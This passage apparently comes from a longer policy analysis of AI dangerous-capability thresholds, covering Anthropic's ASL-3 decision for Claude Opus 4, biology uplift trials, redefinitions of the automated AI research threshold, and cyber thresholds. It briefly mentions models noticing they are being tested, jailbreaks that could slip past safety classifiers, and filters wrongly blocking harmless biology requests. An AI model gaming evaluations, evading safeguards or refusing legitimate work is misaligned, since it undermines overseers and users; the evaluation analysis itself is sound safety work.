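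Surveys have to be repeated because populations can change. Bettridge allows a survey to be used for eight years in ordinary cases, but only four if the recovery factor is already below 1 for other reasons. After that, staff should normally adjust N_min for possible changes since the survey, for instance by simulating a range of growth rates and taking the 20th percentile of the results.

Repeated assessments also provide the evidence for σ, but most fish stocks lack them. By 2011, scientists had assessed fewer than 30 percent of the roughly 90 species in the Pacific groundfish plan, and some of those only once. Ralston and colleagues pooled the errors from well-studied stocks to estimate σ for the rest, assuming that those stocks would show similar errors.

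When a marine mammal survey is too old for staff to project the population forward reliably, they declare PBR undetermined, which the guidelines distinguish from a limit of zero. The rule becomes stricter as the data get worse, but it gives no limit at all once the data are too poor to use.

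## Claude Opus 4 and the biological weapons threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. This was the first time Anthropic applied its policy's rule that poor evidence leads to stricter safeguards. In marine mammal protection, by contrast, poor evidence can leave a population with no limit on deaths.

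When it released Opus 4, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections. It planned to keep testing the model and might remove the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

### The burden of proof

Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, meant to show that a model is below a threshold. A model able to give dangerous help should do well on them, so a poor score is evidence of safety, but a good score is much weaker evidence of danger because a model may know the answers and still be little use to an attacker. Anthropic needs rule-in tests to show that a model has crossed the threshold. These set a higher bar and usually involve experiments with people. In the system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said that rule-in tests were much harder to carry out and that it had concentrated on ruling the threshold out.

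Anthropic's policy required proof that a model was safe enough for the company's ordinary protections, called ASL-2. Anthropic could not prove this for Opus 4, so it released the model under the stricter ASL-3 protections. If the policy had required proof of danger instead, the same evidence would probably have led to a release under ASL-2.

Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 was partly planned in advance. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need them but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After releasing it, the company decided to put the protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve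 them through use. Planning ahead also meant that Anthropic did not have to delay a finished model while it built safeguards.

### The uplift trial

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with such a trial.

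The control group scored 25 percent on average, with an error of plus or minus 13 points. The group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42 percent, plus or minus 11. Anthropic divided these scores by the control group's and reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

In Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the 2.8 cut-off to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

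The uncertainty in the results supports that judgement. Anthropic did not define its plus-or-minus figures, so the table gives an approximate 95 percent range for Opus 4's uplift under each of three common meanings of those figures. The first row assumes nine people in each group.

| If the plus-or-minus figure is | Range for the uplift |
|---|---|
| the spread of individual scores (standard deviation) | 1.8 to 3.6 |
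| a 95% confidence interval for each average | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| the standard error of each average | 0.8 to 7.6 |

Every range includes the lower cut-off of 2.8, so the trial could not show that the true uplift was below it. Even in the first row, with no other information, there is about a 29 percent chance that the true uplift was above the cut-off. For Sonnet 4, the same calculation gives a range of 1.2 to 2.5, which is entirely below the cut-off.

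The trial also could not have shown that Opus 4 was dangerous; it could only clear the model or leave the question open. Because the control group scored 25 percent, even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times, below the upper cut-off. Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, the trial could not have met it either, because the largest possible gain was 75 points.

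A larger trial would have narrowed the ranges but left doubt about what a written plan shows. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so even the plans with higher scores were not workable. Anthropic considered written trials a much weaker guide than real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to put into words). It still kept similar cut-offs as a precaution. Anthropic used a probabilistic model to make its best estimate of how a score translates into real danger, and admitted that it was unsure of the answer.

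### Other tests of Opus 4

Anthropic's other biology tests gave conflicting results.

| Test | Level of concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Experts' average score | Above it |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Three of four |

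Opus 4 scored above the upper cut-off on one virology task but well below the level of concern on the weapons questions, where it did slightly worse than its predecessor. Anthropic had limited confidence in both the weapons questions and the question-based virology test, which covered troubleshooting. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the virology test, so it no longer distinguished between models, and the weapons scores were unreliable because people graded the answers. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the models over three days, thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail.

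Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 is harder to reconcile with the burden of proof. The model scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic noted that this was below the rule-in level and released the model under ASL-2. But the policy required Anthropic to rule the threshold out, and a score below the rule-in level did not do that by itself. The company could reply that it had to judge all the evidence together, and that the trial and the specialists both placed Sonnet 4 clearly below Opus 4. However, the trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not expect further testing to change its conclusion.

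### The laboratory trial

Weeks after the release, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) questioned how well such tests measure an amateur's chances of developing a weapon, which depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

Anthropic had run a small study in 2024 in which eight people followed basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported no sign of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well. That suggested tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought, although the procedures were simple and the group was tiny.

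Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025, with funding from the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and had no human guidance. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

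The main measure was how many people completed three harmless tasks that stand in for the central steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

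With only nine successes, a few different outcomes would have changed the ratio substantially. If two more participants with models had succeeded and one fewer without them, it would have been about 1.5. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of roughly 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would fail to detect a true doubling of the odds of success about 64 percent of the time.

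The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI models did better at growing cells: 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

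Both ranges end just below Anthropic's lower cut-off of 2.8. Taken literally, they would put the models of mid-2025 in the acceptable zone. But the cut-offs apply to a whole attempt, and gains can multiply across its steps. If an attempt has three steps that succeed or fail independently, and a model makes success at each 1.42 times as likely, overall success becomes 2.9 times as likely. With five steps the figure is 5.8, which is above the upper cut-off. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, since the estimate for the three central tasks together was only 1.3. However, a real attempt includes steps that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

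The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded an image for advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. This case shows that a motivated amateur can acquire difficult skills, but it doesn't show how often amateurs succeed or whether biology tolerates mistakes as well as chemistry does.

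### Results that arrive after the model has changed

The participants mostly worked with models available in June 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 came out days before it ended. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. Anthropic had once estimated that the effective compute of the world's best model was growing about 35-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow tenfold between the first session and publication, more than the company's old sixfold buffer.

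Much of the delay is hard to avoid because cells take days to grow, novices need time to fail and try again, and judges have to check the samples. A larger or longer trial would have given more precise results, but the models it tested would have been even older by the time it finished.

Such a trial could still help researchers interpret quick tests. If they know how the models of mid-2025 scored on written questions and how much those models helped in the laboratory, they can start to estimate how much a model with a given written score would help. They would need trials of several generations of models to see whether the relationship holds, but so far they have only one large trial, and its result is uncertain.

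How much AI models help novices depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biology expertise up to 13 hours to solve difficult problems from eight sets of tests, all done on computers. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

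The models were from roughly the same period as those in the laboratory trial, so newer AI does not explain the gap between 4.16 and 1.4. The computer study measured correct answers, which models are good at providing, while the laboratory trial measured physical results. Participants in the computer study tended to use the models poorly, and the models often scored higher on their own. By Anthropic's cut-offs, the computer study's interval runs from acceptable uplift to highly dangerous uplift. The cut-offs were not designed for such questions, but the comparison shows how much a classification can depend on the choice of test.

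### The "zone of ambiguity"

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not resolve whether models are dangerous in biology. Six days after they published the results, Anthropic announced the policy update that described biology as a "zone of ambiguity", where quick tests can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous.

The phrase follows from the difference between rule-out and rule-in tests. A model enters the zone when it passes quick tests that would have cleared it if it had failed them. It stays there until a harder experiment shows that it is dangerous or convinces the company that it is safe. More quick testing does little to help. On the virology troubleshooting test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent, nearly three times the expert baseline, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Once a model is that far above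 the experts, a few more points reveal little about what a novice could do with it.

Anthropic's zone of ambiguity describes the state of its evidence and has no ends to plot, unlike the zone of uncertainty around the carbon dioxide boundary, which has a published scale and two published ends. The nearest equivalent is the gap between 2.8 and 5 in the uplift trial, but Anthropic published those cut-offs without the analysis behind them. The company also found that its doubts made a weak case for asking other developers and governments to act.

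### OpenAI and the newest models

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies a model as High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could do this, but chose to treat it as High and turned on the matching safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that these included refusing suspicious requests and sending some for expert review. OpenAI used almost the same words when it classified the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High.

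Both companies acted without proof that the threshold had been crossed, but Anthropic was following a rule in its policy, while OpenAI presented its classification as a choice to be cautious. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. However, a company that is cautious by choice is freer to decide otherwise next time, when caution might be less convenient, than one whose policy requires it.

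The language has since become firmer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic sells the same model to the general public as Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol "meet" the High threshold in biology, according to company safety documentation quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

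These later judgements concern much more capable models, so they do not show whether the 2025 decision about Opus 4 was correct or a false alarm. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4 had been well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, according to the Florida radio station WDBO. That statement does not settle the question either, because the 2025 decision was about novices.

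For the newest models, the uncertainty is now about a higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts such work requires. Mowshowitz likewise thinks GPT-6.2 has probably not reached Critical, OpenAI's level above High, but is not confident of this.

### What precaution costs

Precautionary classification is a good policy when safeguards do little harm. Suppose there was a 29 percent chance that Opus 4 was past the limit, the figure from the narrowest range for the uplift trial. If the safeguards work, applying them does less expected harm than leaving them off, as long as leaving them off a model past the limit is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as applying them to a model that isn't. That condition is easily met when the weapon could start a pandemic.

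Anthropic said its classifiers added only moderate computing costs. But its own testers found a small number of jailbreaks that could potentially get around them, which Anthropic said it could fix. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards, although few used Opus 4.

Legitimate researchers bear much of the remaining burden. Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose that 100 of every million biology requests are dangerous, and that a filter blocks 95 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It would block 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so 99 percent of its blocks would be mistakes. If the model is below the threshold, the filter provides little benefit to offset those mistakes.

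Anthropic has faced this problem with its newer models. It set the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards acted in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, across all the topics they covered. They could have affected biologists much more often than that. The cut of about 85 percent in biology blocks that Constantin reported came two months later. If the requests it let through were harmless, at least about 85 percent of the earlier blocks had been false alarms.

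Exemptions can reduce the burden. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for the version with looser safeguards. A company can then keep a strict filter for the public, but researchers must go through verification, and the company must judge correctly whom to trust.

Precaution may have much greater downsides at higher thresholds. Anthropic warned that it might not be able to afford the necessary safeguards alone, or even to build them. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible". If no adequate safeguard exists, the only precaution left is to withhold the model or stop developing it, so a false alarm would mean losing all the model's benefits.

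That gives a developer a reason to define the higher threshold narrowly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new wording may describe the feared capability more precisely. But Anthropic also acknowledged that its models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift, so it would have struggled to show that they were below the old threshold.

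## The threshold for automated AI research and its changing definition

Anthropic made several changes to its thresholds in 2026, including the narrower wording for novel biological weapons. It has redefined its threshold for automated AI research four times since adding it in October 2024. Although faster AI research is not harmful in itself, Anthropic worries that capabilities could then improve faster than the company can test them, which would make every other danger arrive sooner.

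### From software tasks to a whole research staff

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model reached the lower one when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one when it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Both were hard to test for directly, so Anthropic first tested for an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model that failed this test was below both thresholds, and once a model passed, Anthropic had to start testing for the thresholds themselves.

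| Policy version | Definition, or the main change to it |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Significantly advancing AI development |
| March 2025 | Lower level: automating an entry-level researcher. Higher level: dramatic acceleration of progress |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | "Progress" means the capabilities of AI, not the productivity of researchers |
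| July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or doubling the rate of progress in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

The July 2026 version was still the latest in November. Anthropic plans a separate framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

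### What it means to double the rate of progress

A developer doubles its rate of progress when it makes two years' progress in one, which requires much more than doubling a year's gain in effective compute. In Anthropic's example, a developer triples its training computation in a year and also makes its methods three times as efficient, so effective compute rises ninefold. Two such years would bring an 81-fold rise (9 × 9), so the developer would have to achieve that rise in a single year to double its rate of progress.

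To meet Anthropic's threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computation, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

Nobody can observe the first baseline, because it would require Anthropic's researchers to work without AI, and they already use it. The second baseline comes from past records, but somebody has to decide when AI's contribution became significant. If the baseline period includes some AI help, the baseline is too high and the threshold is harder to reach. The table shows how much the choice of baseline matters for a year in which effective compute rises 81-fold.

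| Baseline gain per year | Gain needed to double the rate | How an 81-fold year would count |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 2.5 times the baseline rate |
| 9-fold | 81-fold | 2.0 times |
| 12-fold | 144-fold | 1.8 times |
| 35-fold | 1,225-fold | 1.2 times |

The last row uses the baseline from Anthropic's 2025 policy. Anthropic calculated it by multiplying a 4.2-fold annual rise in training computation by a 2.8-fold gain from better methods and its informal estimate of a threefold gain from improvements after training.

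The July 2026 revision addressed a case in which the two baselines give different answers. Suppose progress had been ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because AI might only keep offsetting a slowdown from other causes. That is reasonable if the purpose is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, as Anthropic intends, but a company in this position would already depend on AI for half of its progress.

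The April revision ruled out a reading that would have set the threshold much lower. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, explains why doubling researchers' productivity falls well short of doubling progress. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments contribute equally to better methods, so the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour.

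In Cotra's model, if training computation still only triples each year, better methods must supply a 27-fold gain to reach the 81-fold total in Anthropic's example. Since 27 is three cubed, methods must improve at three times the old rate, which takes nine times as much research labour. Doubling labour would raise the total annual gain only from ninefold to about 14-fold. Cotra thinks the labour needed today may be closer to ten times the old amount, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

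### Tests that reached their ceiling

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had reached the ceiling on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so a high score no longer showed how far a model was from the threshold. Models may also notice they are being tested, which makes reassuring results less reliable.

METR's best-known measure now has a similar problem. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model would complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. METR then runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

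OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes under the original method. This is just inside the range of Anthropic's old checkpoint, but does not mean GPT-5 could do every two-hour task. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

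In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and recalculated its time horizon estimates. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55 percent, to roughly three and a half hours, while those for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent (METR, 2026). The horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from about tenfold a year to about 17-fold, though the models had not changed. METR's confidence intervals are meant to show how much an estimate might vary with a new set of tasks, and the new overall doubling time fell within the old interval. Still, the revision made measured progress since 2024 about 22 percent faster, which matters for a threshold defined by a rate of progress.

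When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Asking the staff

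Claude Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on Anthropic's tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher. The most important question was whether the model could do so within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five employees did not initially choose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

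METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The other 15 respondents put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up. This is weak reassurance, because they would have given the same answer if each had thought the chance was 45 percent. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting respondents give any figure.

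The survey's wording may have influenced the answers too. Anthropic told staff in the introduction that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Satterthwaite described the same asymmetry in fisheries, where reviewers examine bad news more closely than good news. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

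METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. It also pointed out that a model could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but removed nothing from it.

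Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are also hard to rely on. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally put the speed-up from internal models at about 12 times, close to her own rough figure of ten. But after running randomised trials with software developers, METR doubts that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an internal system called Model 2, which the company did not plan to release. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead on Anthropic's general index of capabilities. But it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5.

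### An estimate of almost exactly two

Anthropic estimated in its August risk report that the acceleration was less than a factor of two, so the threshold had not been reached. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before. Anthropic expressed even more doubt in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

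METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report. With a ninefold baseline, that gives a 76-fold annual gain, while a factor of 2 gives an 81-fold gain, and the difference is far too small to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

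METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The threshold of two is well inside that range, as the cut-off of 2.8 was inside every range for Opus 4's biology trial.

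The cause of the speedup is also uncertain. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. If progress had already sped up for other reasons, that faster period might belong in the baseline, which would make the threshold harder to reach. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

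On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) argues that the two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

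Acting on a forecast is sensible because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. The forecast therefore serves as a safety buffer. But Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders cannot check the buffer's size.

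When the threshold is met, the policy calls for closer monitoring of Anthropic's own research. This includes keeping comprehensive logs of critical work and using AI systems to search those logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. The policy also requires outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. Anthropic based its decision on models that do not yet exist, so it is unclear whether the review requirement applies to any of its current models.

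### A common threshold for all developers

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing each company's own definition with a minimum standard that outsiders could audit and any company could exceed. The paper derives its cyber threshold from expected harm. Because faster AI research has no single path to harm, the paper bases its threshold for automated AI research on the observed rate of progress. An auditor would measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and then determine whether a new model breaks that trend.

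Anterola and colleagues argue that this would cover the language of all three major companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It would also let auditors apply the same measure to each. However, Anthropic's experience shows how much depends on the details of each step:

- **Quantifying progress.** METR's estimates for a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. An index based on public models would also miss systems such as Model 2, which a company uses for research but does not release.
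- **Setting the baseline.** As AI takes over more of the work, recent data become less suitable as a record of progress without AI. An older baseline avoids this problem but may reflect a period when computation or staff grew at a different rate.
- **Detecting a break.** One unusually good model may be a lucky result or a one-off improvement, but waiting for more models delays the response.

Suppose, for example, that an index normally rises by one point a month and that each model's score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The rate then doubles, and a developer releases a model every three months. The first new model should score three points above the old trend, but chance alone would produce a score that high about 7 percent of the time. The second should score six points above it, which chance would almost never produce. An auditor who wants to be confident that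 progress has sped up may therefore have to wait six months, during which the developer has made a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

Agreeing on a common measure would not justify setting the limit at doubling. No study has shown that AI research becomes unmanageable at twice the old rate rather than at 1.5 or three times that rate. Doubling is a reasonable warning level, but like the biodiversity boundary, it does not mark a known tipping point.

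### Learning from experience or moving the line

Anthropic had good reasons for its changes. The software tasks had become too easy to be informative, and it was hard to judge whether a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. The company logged each revision publicly and admitted in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also took some precautions that its policy did not strictly require. After deciding that Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level threshold, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it found its assessment "more subjective than we would like".

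Given their timing, these changes can also be read less generously. Anthropic made that admission on 10 February 2026, two weeks before it published the rewritten policy, and the current version no longer has an entry-level threshold. The July revision took effect one week before the date on which METR considers Anthropic's models to have plausibly crossed the threshold. The April and July revisions both excluded cases that could have counted under the earlier wording. Mowshowitz expects companies to modify or otherwise ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

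The first reading explains the definitions better. The old ones had real defects, and a company determined never to reach its threshold would not have announced in November that it had reached it. But the 2026 rewrite also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause and changed the default for uncertain cases. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show otherwise, whereas the threshold now counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. The doubts in the August report might well have triggered the earlier rule, which Anthropic could have kept while fixing the defects in the old tests.

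Anthropic could make future revisions easier to judge by assessing the next few models under both the old and new definitions. Outsiders would then see whether a model had stayed below the threshold because of what it could do or because the wording had changed.

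## Cyberattack thresholds and the attempt to derive one from expected harm

Anthropic set a threshold for automated AI research but has never set one for cyberattacks. In its 2025 policy, the company expressed concern about models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but wrote that neither the threshold nor the necessary safeguards were clear. It dropped the category in February 2026 without settling either point, as Anterola and colleagues note in their comparison of company policies. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but its policy doesn't commit the company to adding safeguards if a model reaches a particular test result.

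### Thresholds for ability and thresholds for harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

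OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it committed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level.

Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the resulting harm. In the September 2025 wording, a model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws automatically, but defenders also use it and repair most of the flaws before attackers reach them. That model has reached OpenAI's High threshold but may add too little harm to reach Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk in terms closer to Google DeepMind's, such as making large attacks much easier to launch or much more damaging.

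Whether a model's cyber capabilities trigger required safeguards depends on its developer's policy. Anterola and colleagues compare two models released in April 2026 on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards for that level. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so any restrictions on the model would be voluntary.

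### OpenAI's classifications

OpenAI's first High classification in cyber was precautionary, like its first in biology. Between August and November 2025, its models' scores rose from 27 to 76 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into practice systems to find hidden text, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI judged the higher-scoring model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below High but expected others to cross the threshold soon. It also judged GPT-5.2-Codex below High, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* calls "very capable" in cyber.

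In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, overstated this finding when he wrote that it was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI later classified both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

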